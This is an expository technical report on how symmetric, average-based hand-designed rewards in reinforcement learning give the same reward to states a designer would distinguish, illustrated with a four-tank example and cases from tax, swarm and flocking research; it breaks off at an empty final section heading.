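# Rewards that cannot tell states apart: how symmetry in hand-designed rewards stalls reinforcement learning

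## What rewards, states and symmetries are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and in many applications a person has written the formula that computes it. These formulas often use summaries, such as an average or a total. A summary stays the same under many changes to what it summarises, so the formula can give the same reward to a situation its designer would reject as to the one its designer wanted. Mathematicians call this kind of sameness symmetry. Most research on symmetry in reinforcement learning treats it as helpful. There is no founding paper on whether symmetry in a reward can also stall training, and the relevant results come from separate lines of work on symmetric decision problems, on optimisation and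 on inferring goals from behaviour.

### States, policies and value

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto present in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. At each discrete time step, the agent observes a state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state.

Suppose, for example, that an agent controls four water tanks, each with a level from 0 to 9. A state is a full description of the agent's situation, here a list of four levels such as (4, 3, 2, 1). There are 10,000 possible states. At each step the agent raises one tank by one level, lowers one tank by one level, or leaves all four alone, which makes nine actions. A move that would take a tank below 0 or above 9 has no effect. The designer wants the levels to be (1, 2, 3, 4), in that order.

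The dynamics of the process are the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For the tanks, they are all 0 or 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that matters for the future. If the pumps responded with a delay, the state would have to include the water still on its way as well as the four levels.

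A policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which the agent chooses actions. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, and the agent's aim is to make the return as large as possible on average:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards in the return. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

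Suppose the agent earns 1 on reaching (1, 2, 3, 4), which ends the run, and 0 everywhere else. The shortest route from (1, 2, 3, 1) takes three moves, so with γ = 0.9 the value of that state under an optimal policy is 0.81. The shortest route from (4, 3, 2, 1) takes eight moves, so the value of that state is about 0.48. Both values are far lower under a policy that picks actions at random, because a state's value depends on what the agent does afterwards.

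### What makes a reward hand-designed

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". That goal still has to be expressed as a number. One way is reward learning, in which an algorithm infers the reward from data such as expert demonstrations or comparisons between two courses of behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses how far such data can determine the reward. A hand-designed reward is instead an explicit formula over features that the designer has chosen to measure.

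In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) describe how to design a reward function for a car. The designer starts from objectives such as minimising collisions or discomfort, finds a measurable stand-in for each (peak acceleration, a passenger's satisfaction score), and combines the stand-ins in a weighted sum. The process is less orderly in practice. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues (2021) corresponded with researchers who had published self-driving systems. All eight teams that described their process had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or features until the trained policy looked satisfactory.

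Language models now do part of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model drafts a reward as a short Python function, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the draft based on the result. In one round on a button-pressing task for a robot arm, a single model wrote eight rewards. The policy trained on the best one succeeded 89% of the time, and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. Most of these rewards are still weighted sums, and they all count as hand-designed because each is an explicit formula over chosen features.

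When a reward is a weighted sum of features, two states with the same features receive the same reward whatever the weights, so only a new feature can separate them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that later rounds of automated revision mainly tune coefficients, which leaves such ties in place.

The designer of the tanks might reason that levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4 average 2.5, and choose the mean level m(s) as the only feature:

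R(s) = −|m(s) − 2.5|

At (1, 2, 3, 4) this reward reaches its maximum, 0. It also reaches 0 at (4, 3, 2, 1).

### Transformations, orbits and level sets

A transformation of states is a rule that turns every state into a state. "Swap the levels of tanks 1 and 2" is one. A reward is invariant under a transformation if applying the transformation never changes the reward. With g for the transformation and g·s for the state it makes out of s, the condition reads

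R(g·s) = R(s) for every state s.

The mean-level reward satisfies this for every rearrangement of the four tanks. There are 24 rearrangements, counting the one that moves nothing. They form a group, because each can be undone by one of the 24, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single rearrangement.

The orbit of a state is the set of all states that the transformations can turn it into. The orbit of (1, 2, 3, 4) contains all 24 orderings. States with repeated levels have smaller orbits. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the general rule that the size of an orbit is the size of the group divided by the number of transformations that leave the state unchanged. Four of the 24 rearrangements leave (2, 2, 3, 3) unchanged, so its orbit has 24/4 = 6 states.

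A level set is the set of all states that receive the same reward. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) points out that a transformation that leaves a function invariant can only move a point to points where the function has the same output. Orbits therefore lie inside level sets. A level set can contain more than one orbit. The state (2, 2, 3, 3) has mean 2.5 and so shares a level set with (1, 2, 3, 4), but no reordering turns one into the other.

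Some ties are hard to describe with groups. A reward that depends only on the gap between the fullest and emptiest tanks stays the same when all four levels rise by one, but a tank at level 9 cannot rise, so the shift is not defined for every state. Level sets are safer in such cases because they don't require a transformation.

### Symmetry in the reward, the dynamics and the learner

In many problems the reward depends on the action as well as the state, and a transformation then has to act on both. Van der Pol and colleagues use the example of a pole balanced on a cart. A pole falling to the right calls for the mirror image of the push that saves a pole falling to the left. They state separate conditions for the reward and for the dynamics:

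R(g·s, g·a) = R(s, a)

p(g·s′ | g·s, g·a) = p(s′ | s, a)

The tanks meet both conditions under the mean-level reward. If we swap tanks 1 and 2, along with the actions "raise tank 1" and "raise tank 2", everything happens as before with the two tanks exchanged. If tank 1 has a leak, the dynamics are no longer symmetric, because it matters which tank holds the water, but the reward is still symmetric.

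The opposite case is common in robotics. Sonmez, Junnarkar and Arcak (2024), in *Exploiting Symmetry in Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Asymmetric Rewards*, study cars that have to park. A car handles the same way wherever it stands and whichever way it faces, but the reward is tied to one parking spot, so shifting or turning the car changes its reward. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, argue that real environments almost never have full symmetry. An obstacle is enough to break it, because a move that works in one direction runs into a wall once the scene is rotated. They measure how far each state departs from symmetry, with one number for the reward and another for the transitions.

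The learner can also have symmetry. Van der Pol and colleagues build policy networks whose weights force mirrored actions in mirrored states. This suits the pole task but can ruin others. *SiT* (Weissenbacher, Agarwal and Kawahara, 2024) shows a frame from a cave-flying game that becomes unsolvable when six patches of the image are rearranged. An agent whose network ignores patch order cannot pick out the features that matter. The tank agent does not have this problem, because it reads all four levels and can tell (1, 2, 3, 4) from (4, 3, 2, 1). An agent that saw only the mean level would confuse the two under any reward, so rewriting the reward would not help.

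When the reward and the dynamics share a symmetry, the agent can treat a whole orbit as one case. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) gives two examples. In tic-tac-toe, an opening cross in any corner is the same move once the board is rotated. In a circular corridor of three rooms with a reward for returning to the middle one, the two outer rooms merge into one, which reduces six state–action pairs to three. Symmetry also reduces the experience an agent needs. Mazouz and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of poor episodes that falls in proportion to the sizes of the orbits, and *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (Cioba, Kayal and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds in which the number of orbits replaces the number of state–action pairs.

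These gains all depend on the merged states being interchangeable for the designer's purpose. Any corner of a tic-tac-toe board is as good as another, but tank 1 at level 4 is a failure if the designer wanted it at level 1. The equation R(g·s) = R(s) holds in both cases, and neither the reward nor the dynamics shows the difference, which lies in what the designer wanted.

### Two meanings of invariance

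Research on reward design also uses "invariance" to mean that the optimal policy stays the same when the reward function is transformed. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which transformations leave the optimal policy unchanged. Two examples are multiplying every reward by the same positive number and potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in a score assigned to states. Skalse and colleagues catalogue such transformations and use them to work out which reward functions a given kind of data cannot distinguish.

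The two properties are independent. A reward of 1 at (1, 2, 3, 4) and 0 elsewhere changes when the tanks swap places, so it is not invariant in the sense of R(g·s) = R(s). Doubling it still leaves its optimal policies unchanged, as doubling any reward does.

Baroncini and colleagues prove that, when the reward and the dynamics share a symmetry, potential-based shaping preserves it if and only if the added score is the same throughout each orbit. A designer could therefore break the symmetry of the mean-level reward by adding a score that favours (1, 2, 3, 4) over (4, 3, 2, 1). The optimal policies would stay the same, including those that settle on the wrong order.

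### Same reward, same value, stalled training

This report tests whether a reward can block learning by giving the same reward to states the designer would distinguish. Three claims are easy to confuse: that two states receive the same reward, that the agent values them equally, and that the agent stops improving during training.

States with the same immediate rewards can have different values. Sutton and Barto give the example of an agent that moves at random on a five-by-five grid, with γ = 0.9. Every move from the centre cell, or from the cells directly above and below it, gives a reward of 0. But the centre has a value of 0.7, the cell above it 2.3 and the cell below it −0.4. These values differ because a state's value includes the discounted value of the next state, and the upper cells are closer to two squares that give rewards of 10 and 5.

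Equal values also don't stop training. Suppose the tanks start at (9, 9, 9, 9) under the mean-level reward. Each time the agent lowers a tank by 1, the mean drops by 0.25 and the reward rises by the same amount, so the agent has a steady signal until the mean reaches 2.5. A plot of reward against training time could climb smoothly to the maximum. The agent would then have learned all it could from the reward, but it would reach (1, 2, 3, 4) only by luck, because the reward is the same for every state with a mean of 2.5.

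An exercise in the same textbook chapter comes closer to a real stall. A designer gives a maze robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting, and finds that it shows no improvement. Sutton and Barto leave the explanation to the reader. Every run that ends in escape has a return of exactly 1, however many steps it takes, so if the robot always escapes eventually, escaping sooner does not increase its return. A reward of −1 for every step in the maze would give faster runs higher returns.

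Training can also stall when the reward singles out the right state. The reward of 1 at (1, 2, 3, 4) and 0 elsewhere distinguishes the target from its 23 rearrangements, but an untrained agent moving at random among 10,000 states will seldom reach it, and until it does, every run earns a reward of 0.

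## How averages give different states the same reward

Under the mean-level reward, an agent that leaves the four tanks at (4, 3, 2, 1) earns as much as one that reaches (1, 2, 3, 4). Designers also build rewards from measures of spread, inequality or agreement, and each measure stays the same under a different set of changes. Papers that propose such rewards tend to give the formula without listing these invariances, but a little algebra is enough to find them.

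### Mean, variance and ratios

Like reordering, any set of changes that adds up to zero leaves the mean the same. If the agent moves two units from tank 4 to tank 1, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (3, 2, 3, 2), and the mean is still 2.5.

The variance measures spread as the average squared difference between the levels and their mean. In (1, 2, 3, 4) the differences are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their squares average 1.25. Moving water between tanks usually changes the variance. For example, (3, 2, 3, 2) holds the same total but has a variance of 0.25. Raising every tank by the same amount raises the mean equally, so the differences and the variance don't change. The states (1, 2, 3, 4) and (6, 7, 8, 9) therefore have the same variance, and a reward based on variance alone does not indicate how much water the tanks should hold.

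Ratios let a designer compare large and small systems, or keep the result independent of the unit of measurement. The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by the mean. Doubling every level doubles both, so (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 6, 8) have the same coefficient, about 0.45. Adding 5 to every level instead gives (6, 7, 8, 9) and lowers the coefficient to about 0.15, because the mean grows while the standard deviation stays the same.

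### Standardised scores

Standardising a level means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes any shift common to all the levels, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. For levels (1, 2, 3, 4), the standard deviation is about 1.118 and the standardised levels are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Averaging a function of these scores over the tanks then removes the information about which tank has which level.

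The simplest averages of this kind are useless as rewards because they are constant. Standardised scores always average 0, and their squares always average 1. The only exception is when all four levels are equal, because the standard deviation is then 0 and the scores are undefined. A designer has to average a higher power of the scores to get a reward that varies.

The average fourth power, called kurtosis, is large when a few parts lie far from the rest. The squares of the four scores above are 1.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8. Squaring these gives the fourth powers, 3.24, 0.04, 0.04 and 3.24, which average 1.64.

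If the tanks had no upper limit, the states (1, 2, 3, 4), (4, 3, 2, 1), (11, 12, 13, 14) and (10, 20, 30, 40) would all have scores with an average fourth power of 1.64, even though the last state holds ten times as much water as the target. The second state has the same scores as the first in another order. The third has the same distances from the mean as the first. In the fourth, the distances and the standard deviation are both ten times as large as in the first, so the scores are the same.

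### Counting the ties

Each tank holds between 0 and 9 units, so we can count how many of the 10,000 states have the same value as the target for each statistic.

| Statistic | Changes that never alter it | States that share the target's value, including the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Reordering; changes that sum to zero | 282 |
| Variance | Reordering; a common shift | 168 |
| Coefficient of variation | Reordering; rescaling | 48 |
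| Average fourth power of standardised levels | Reordering; a common shift; rescaling | 288 |

Ten units can be divided among four tanks in 286 ways, but four of these put all ten units in one tank, which holds only nine. The other 282 are the states with a mean of 2.5. The 168 states with the target's variance are the 24 orderings of each of the seven runs of four consecutive levels, from (0, 1, 2, 3) to (6, 7, 8, 9). Only the orderings of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 6, 8) share the target's coefficient of variation. The 288 states in the last row are all the orderings of four equally spaced levels, with gaps of 1, 2 or 3.

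The mean discards more than the order of the levels. Ignoring which tank has which level reduces the 10,000 states to 715 collections of four levels, each of which is one orbit under the rearrangements. Adding up the levels in each collection leaves only 37 possible totals, from 0 to 36, so the mean takes only 37 values.

This is why a level set can be much larger than an orbit. The target's level set under the mean contains its own orbit of 24 states and 21 other orbits, including those of (9, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 2, 2). Zero-sum changes connect these orbits. A designer who checked the reward only for symmetry under swaps would find 23 unwanted states tied with the target and miss the other 258.

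The number of states that share a mean also varies. A mean of 4.5 is common to 670 states, but only (0, 0, 0, 0) has a mean of 0 and only (9, 9, 9, 9) has a mean of 9, because an average reaches its extreme value only when every part does. A designer who wanted all the tanks empty could therefore safely use the mean.

Turning the mean into a reward can only add ties between states. The formula −|m(s) − 2.5| gives totals of 9 and 11 the same reward because both are one unit from the target total of 10. As a result, the 37 distinct means produce only 27 distinct rewards.

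### Combining several averages

The target's variance is 1.25, and among the 282 states with a mean of 2.5, only the 24 orderings of the target have that variance. A designer could therefore penalise both errors:

R(s) = −|m(s) − 2.5| − |v(s) − 1.25|

where v(s) is the variance. This reward reaches its maximum of 0 at 24 states instead of 282. Below the maximum, though, adding the penalties creates new ties, because an error in one statistic can stand in for an error in the other. The state (2, 3, 4, 5) has the right variance and a mean that is too high by 1. The state (2, 2, 3, 3) has the right mean and a variance that is too low by 1. Both receive −1.

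Different collections can have the same mean and variance. The states (6, 4, 0, 0) and (7, 1, 1, 1) both have mean 2.5 and variance 6.75, but the first has two empty tanks and the second has one nearly full tank, which are quite different problems for an operator. The average cube of the levels distinguishes them, since it is 70 for the first state and 86.5 for the second.

Corso, Cavalleri and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets*, prove that telling apart all collections of n real numbers requires at least n continuous statistics, which change only slightly when the numbers change slightly. They also show that n moments, which are averages of successive powers of the numbers, are enough.

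*Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) proves that if two lists of M numbers have the same sums of first, second and higher powers up to the Mth, the lists can differ only in order. The proof builds from each list the polynomial whose roots are the numbers in that list. The Newton–Girard formulas determine the polynomial's coefficients from the sums of powers, so lists with equal sums give identical polynomials, which have the same roots.

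Four averages are therefore enough to determine the levels in four tanks, apart from their order. A reward that penalised errors in the averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴ would reach its maximum only at the 24 orderings of the target, even if the levels could be fractions. Adding more symmetric averages would not distinguish these orderings, because every symmetric average has the same value at all of them, including (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1).

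### What permutation invariance alone costs

Zaheer and colleagues also describe the general form of a function that does not depend on order. When the parts come from a countable set, such as the whole numbers, a function f of the parts x₁, …, xₙ is permutation-invariant exactly when someone can write it as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ))

for some choice of φ and ρ. The inner function φ transforms each part separately, the results are summed, and the outer function ρ turns the sum into the answer. The mean is a special case. Here φ(x) is the pair (1, x), so the sum contains the number of parts and their total, and ρ divides the total by the number.

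The choice of φ determines how much information about the state the sum keeps. If φ(x) = 10ˣ for the tanks, the state (1, 2, 3, 4) has the sum 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110, and (2, 2, 3, 3) has the sum 2,200. Each digit counts the tanks at one level, and with only four tanks no digit exceeds 4. All 715 collections therefore get different sums, and the only information lost is the order of the tanks.

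Zaheer and colleagues use a code of this kind, with powers of 4, in their proof for sets without repeated elements. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) extends the result to collections with repeats and compares the sum with two weaker summaries, the mean and the maximum. With a suitable φ, a sum can preserve the whole collection. A mean can preserve only the proportions, so it cannot distinguish two red items and two green ones from one of each. A maximum can preserve only which distinct items are present. The difference between sum and mean matters for a reward averaged over a population whose size can change, but not for a fixed set of four tanks.

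The formula has limits when the parts are real numbers. Zaheer and colleagues prove it for continuous functions of a fixed number of parts and conjecture that it holds in general. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) reports that later work found invariant functions that the formula cannot express when the parts come from an uncountable set. The formula does hold for continuous functions of at most p numbers, with φ producing p numbers for each part.

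A code like 10ˣ would also make an awkward reward, because raising a tank from 8 to 9 adds 900 million to the sum, while raising one from 0 to 1 adds 9. The example shows what an order-free reward can distinguish, but not that an agent would learn well from it. Mean field reinforcement learning, a method for very large populations, is more practical. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) explains that the method replaces the population with one representative agent coupled to the population's distribution. Despite the method's name, the state includes the whole distribution, not only its mean.

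### Rewards for equality

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained a simulated government to set income taxes for simulated workers who gather materials, trade them and build houses for coins. One of the government's objectives is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality depends on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that compares the gaps between agents with the total they own:

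Gini = (sum of |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × total coins)

equality = 1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini

Here Cᵢ is the number of coins agent i has, and N is the number of agents. If four agents have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the Gini index is 0.25 and equality is 2/3. Swapping two agents' coins changes neither value, and neither does dividing everyone's coins by ten, which leaves 1, 2, 3 and 4. If each agent then gains ten coins, giving 11, 12, 13 and 14, equality rises to 0.93.

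Multiplying by productivity removes the invariance to scale, since doubling everyone's coins doubles the product. But the product has a less obvious invariance. If C₁ to C₄ are the coins of four agents from poorest to richest, the total cancels and the formula simplifies to

equality × productivity = 2C₁ + (4/3)C₂ + (2/3)C₃

The product of productivity and equality does not depend on the richest agent's coins. It is about 66.7 for both (10, 20, 30, 40) and (10, 20, 30, 400), because the extra coins raise productivity and lower equality by the same factor. This holds for any number of agents.

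The government's reward at each step is the change in this product, so it gets no reward for a step in which only the richest agent gains coins. That agent's income can still affect the government's later rewards, because the simulation shares tax revenue equally among all agents and the richest agent's taxes can raise the other three terms. The ties did not prevent learning. In a world with four agents, the trained government scored 12% higher on this objective than the Saez tax, a well-known formula from economic theory. The designer may even want the reward to ignore swaps, if the tax system is meant to treat people alike.

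*TaxAI* (2023), another tax simulator, includes a government reward equal to the negative product of the Gini indices of income and wealth. The formula computes the two indices separately, so swapping incomes between households while their wealth stays the same does not change the reward. An economy in which the wealthiest households earn the most can therefore receive the same reward as one in which the least wealthy earn the most. If all incomes are equal, the reward is 0, its maximum, however unequal the wealth.

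### Rewards for swarms

A common way to measure alignment in a swarm is to draw an arrow of length 1 for each member's heading, average the arrows and take the length of the result. This length, called the order parameter, is 1 when everyone faces the same way. It is near 0 both when headings are random and when half the swarm moves left and half moves right. In a simulation in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), agents settled into a band containing streams that moved in opposite directions. Neighbours inside the band were probably almost perfectly aligned, yet the order parameter for the whole swarm stayed near 0. The simulation used the order parameter as a measurement, but a reward based on it would have been nearly the same for this band as for random headings.

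Even at its maximum, the order parameter does not depend on which way the swarm is moving. Calascibetta, Giraldi and Bec (2025) wanted particles to move right along a channel, so in *Harnessing swarms for directed migration of interacting active particles* they replaced the length of the average arrow with its horizontal component, whose sign separates left from right. Their reward is the number of hops to the right minus the number to the left, per particle and per unit of time. It is still an average, so a jam in which nothing moves and two equal streams passing each other both earn 0.

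The lost detail seems not to have mattered in that task, where the goal was net flow, which is itself an average. Calascibetta and colleagues gave the learner extra measurements of clustering and distance from the walls, and it did no better than with the average orientation alone.

*Multi-Task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Skill Graphs* (2025) uses an alignment penalty to train robots to flock. The penalty divides each velocity by its speed before averaging over neighbours, so it is zero for robots that face the same way at different speeds. The full reward also penalises robots for being too close together or too far apart, so a lasting difference in speed would still lower the reward by changing their spacing.

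*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems* (2018) includes a task in which agents must gather at one point. Apart from a small penalty on large actions, the reward depends only on the distances between pairs of agents. Swapping agents or shifting the whole group does not change the reward, which suits a task where the agents can meet anywhere. In another of the paper's tasks, a team chases a single target, and the reward depends only on the distance from the target to the nearest pursuer. With ten pursuers, the other nine can be anywhere farther away without changing the reward. A team closing in from all sides can therefore receive the same reward as one pursuer working alone.

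In *Flocking Time and Graph Volume in Nonlinear Cucker–Smale Models with Dynamic Networks*, Song and Park (2026) reward a learner for reducing the variance of velocity among 20 agents. Each agent adjusts its velocity towards those of the agents it is linked to, and the learner chooses which of the 190 possible links to switch on. At each step of a successful run, the reward includes 50 times the drop in variance, with a bonus of 100 once the variance falls below a threshold. A run that takes too long ends with a penalty of 100. Adding the same velocity to every agent leaves the variance unchanged, so a flock heading north gets the same reward as one heading south or standing still.

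The tie does no harm in this model, because linked agents pull on each other equally, so the average velocity never changes and no choice of links could turn the flock. The policies aligned the agents in 91% to nearly 100% of test runs, depending on the time limit in training. If the learner could steer each agent directly, the same reward would leave the flock's direction to chance. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) shows that sharing one reward does not make agents interchangeable.

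## When equal reward makes states equal to the agent

Two states that earn the same reward now can lead to different rewards later. Suppose the reward at each step is simply the mean level of the four tanks, tank 4 leaks one unit a step, and the agent has no actions. The states (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4) both have a mean of 1, so both earn 1 now. In (4, 0, 0, 0) the water stays where it is and the reward remains 1 for ever. In (0, 0, 0, 4) the rewards run 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and then 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are

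V(4, 0, 0, 0) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

V(0, 0, 0, 4) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.729 × 0.25 ≈ 2.26

Whether the agent will be indifferent between states connected by a symmetry in the reward formula therefore also depends on the dynamics.

### When values inherit the symmetry

The optimal action value Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If the reward and the dynamics share a symmetry g, the optimal action values share it too:

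Q\*(g·s, g·a) = Q\*(s, a)

The proof uses value iteration, an algorithm that starts from the guess Q₀ = 0 and improves it in rounds:

Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′, and Vₖ(s′) is the largest of the action values Qₖ(s′, a′) in that state.

The initial guess has the symmetry, because it is 0 everywhere. Now suppose Qₖ has it. The transformation only relabels the actions, so the largest action value in g·s equals the largest in s, which means Vₖ(g·s) = Vₖ(s). Summing over every state s′ is also the same as summing over every g·s′, since g only rearranges the states. The next round therefore gives

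Qₖ₊₁(g·s, g·a) = R(g·s, g·a) + γ Σ p(g·s′ | g·s, g·a) Vₖ(g·s′)

= R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′)

= Qₖ₊₁(s, a)

So every round preserves the symmetry. Each round also multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses approach Q\*, which must have the symmetry too. Maximizing Q\* over actions in each state gives V\*(g·s) = V\*(s).

Cioba and colleagues prove a related result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They work backwards from the last step to show that any policy that respects the symmetry has symmetric values, whether or not it is optimal. Neither proof applies to the leaking tank, because both require p(g·s′ | g·s, g·a) to equal p(s′ | s, a), and the leak makes them differ.

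If we remove the leak and restore the reward −|m(s) − 2.5| and the nine actions, all 24 orderings of (1, 2, 3, 4) have the same optimal value, so an ideal agent has no reason to prefer the designer's target to (4, 3, 2, 1).

Symmetry guarantees that the states it relates have equal values, but other states can have equal values too. The state (9, 1, 0, 0) is not a reordering of (1, 2, 3, 4), yet in both states the agent can leave the tanks alone and earn the maximum reward of 0 forever. The agent can always lower some tank when there is too much water or raise one when there is too little, so the optimal value depends only on the mean. All 282 states with a mean of 2.5 therefore have the same optimal value.

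### Shrinking the problem

If the agent doesn't need some distinctions between states, it can solve a smaller problem that leaves them out. An MDP homomorphism maps a Markov decision process to a smaller one. It sends each state s to an abstract state σ(s) and each action a to an abstract action αₛ(a), which may depend on the state. Van der Pol and colleagues require the abstract state-action pair to earn the same reward as the original pair, and the probability of moving to an abstract state to equal the total probability of moving to the original states it stands for.

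The tank problem has 10,000 states and nine actions, or 90,000 state–action pairs. Merging pairs that differ only by a rearrangement of the tanks leaves 5,115. A homomorphism can reduce this further by keeping only the total amount of water and using three actions, "up", "down" and "stay". "Raise tank 1" becomes "up", or "stay" if tank 1 is full while another tank still has room. With 37 possible totals, this leaves 111 pairs.

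A solution to the small problem also solves the large one. Van der Pol and colleagues call converting the solution back "lifting". They divide the probability of an abstract action equally among the actions it stands for. At (9, 9, 9, 9), "down" becomes a one-in-four chance of lowering each tank. An even split works well here, but in other problems it can leave a policy stuck in a symmetric state.

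The problem with 111 pairs has no separate state for (1, 2, 3, 4), so it leaves out the order the designer wanted.

The savings are real when the symmetry is harmless. In 2020, van der Pol and colleagues built symmetric networks by averaging each weight matrix over the transformations. They tested them on pole balancing with a left–right reflection (25 random seeds), a 7-by-7 predator–prey grid with four rotations (20 seeds), and the video game Pong with a reflection (15 seeds). They tuned the learning rate for each network and kept the numbers of trainable parameters comparable.

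The symmetric networks learned faster than standard ones on all three tasks. They also learned faster than networks built the same way but with random or deliberately non-symmetric weights, which suggests that the symmetry itself produced the gain. On Pong they outperformed ordinary networks trained with mirrored data, but those runs stopped at 15 million frames rather than the usual 50 to 200 million, so the comparison covers only early learning. On another game, Breakout, the advantage was much smaller.

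Cioba and colleagues (2025) build the symmetry into a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state–action pairs are and so determines how far the learner generalises from one to the other. They average the kernel over the transformations, so experience with one pair counts fully for its symmetric counterparts. Their upper bound on regret, the total value lost while learning, falls in proportion to the number of transformations.

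In Frozen Lake, a grid game where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, the symmetric kernel used the eight rotations and reflections of a square. Over 2,000 episodes and 20 seeds, it had lower regret than a standard kernel, both when every episode showed a rotated or reflected copy of the same layout and when each layout was new. It also had lower regret in a task of placing eight units on an 8-by-8 grid, although the gap was not always as large as the theory predicts for long runs.

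For learners that store every action value in a table, the bound from Cioba and colleagues grows with the square root of the number of orbits. For the tanks, going from 90,000 pairs to 5,115 orbits would cut that bound to about a quarter of its size.

### Assuming a symmetry that is not there

A learner with built-in symmetry treats symmetric states as the same, even when their rewards or dynamics differ. Chang and colleagues analyse the resulting error by replacing the true reward and dynamics with their averages over the symmetry transformations.

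With the leaking tank, averaging produces a system in which a randomly chosen tank leaks at each step. A tank holding all four units then loses one with probability 1/4 per step, whichever tank it is, so (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4) both have a value of about 5.67. Their true values are 10 and 2.26, so an agent with this model undervalues the first state by 4.3 and overvalues the second by 3.4.

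Chang and colleagues bound such errors in general. Let ε_R be the error that averaging causes in the reward for a state–action pair, and let ε_P be the error in its transition probabilities, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. The error in a single update is then at most

δ = ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P

where V_max is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. The error in the optimal action values is at most the largest δ divided by 1 − γ, which means a factor of 10 when γ = 0.9. A mistake about one state spreads because the states that lead to it inherit part of the error. The bound can be very loose. For the leaking tanks it comes to 1,215, although no state there can have a value above 90.

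Their remedy is to apply the symmetry selectively. They train one predictor that has to respect the symmetry and another that doesn't, and compare their forecasts of the next state. Where the forecasts differ by an unusually large amount, the agent switches from a symmetric network to an unconstrained one.

The agents trained for 100,000 steps with five seeds on a 15-by-15 grid with four rotations, where added obstacles broke the symmetry. The strictly symmetric agent's performance fell fastest as the number of obstacles grew, while the selective agent kept performing well. The selective agent also did best when agents could pass through some obstacles for a penalty of 0.5, which breaks the symmetry of the reward but not of the movements. When a robot arm had to reach a target with the right position and orientation, the strictly symmetric agent's training became unstable or collapsed.

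Strictly symmetric agents still finished with the highest returns in a swimming task where the symmetry was nearly exact. The selective method also takes longer to train, and it offers little over ordinary reinforcement learning when the symmetry fails almost everywhere.

The learner's assumptions, not the reward, cause these failures. The selective agent can correct them because it gets evidence from the environment that the states differ, such as a blocked move. The mean-level reward provides no such evidence about the order of the tanks.

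### Inferring symmetry from reward histories

Agents can also detect symmetries from the rewards they receive. In *Symmetry Learning for Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, Mahajan and Tulabandhula (2017) count how often each sequence of rewards follows each state–action pair. They measure the similarity of two pairs by how much their counts overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the similarity passes a threshold such as 0.8, the method treats the pairs as symmetric, and training penalises the network for giving them different action values.

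Comparing rewards over more steps helps tell states apart. After one step, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4) have the same reward history, a single reward of 1. After two steps, their histories are (1, 1) and (1, 0.75), so the states no longer falsely match.

Mahajan and Tulabandhula prove that the similarity of truly symmetric pairs approaches 1 as the number of episodes grows, assuming uniformly distributed starting states and a symmetric policy. The theorem doesn't rule out false matches, which are likely when the reward is uninformative. In the standard pole-balancing task, for example, the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps the pole up, so almost every short reward history contains only ones.

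They therefore added a reward for staying near the upright, central position. In one setting, their agent then averaged a total reward of 263 per episode, compared with 103 for the same type of agent without the symmetry penalty. In the larger of two three-dimensional grid worlds, where they also added informative rewards, their agent found the optimal policy in 54 episodes, while an agent that used no symmetry information needed 275.

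### Bisimulation and its collapse

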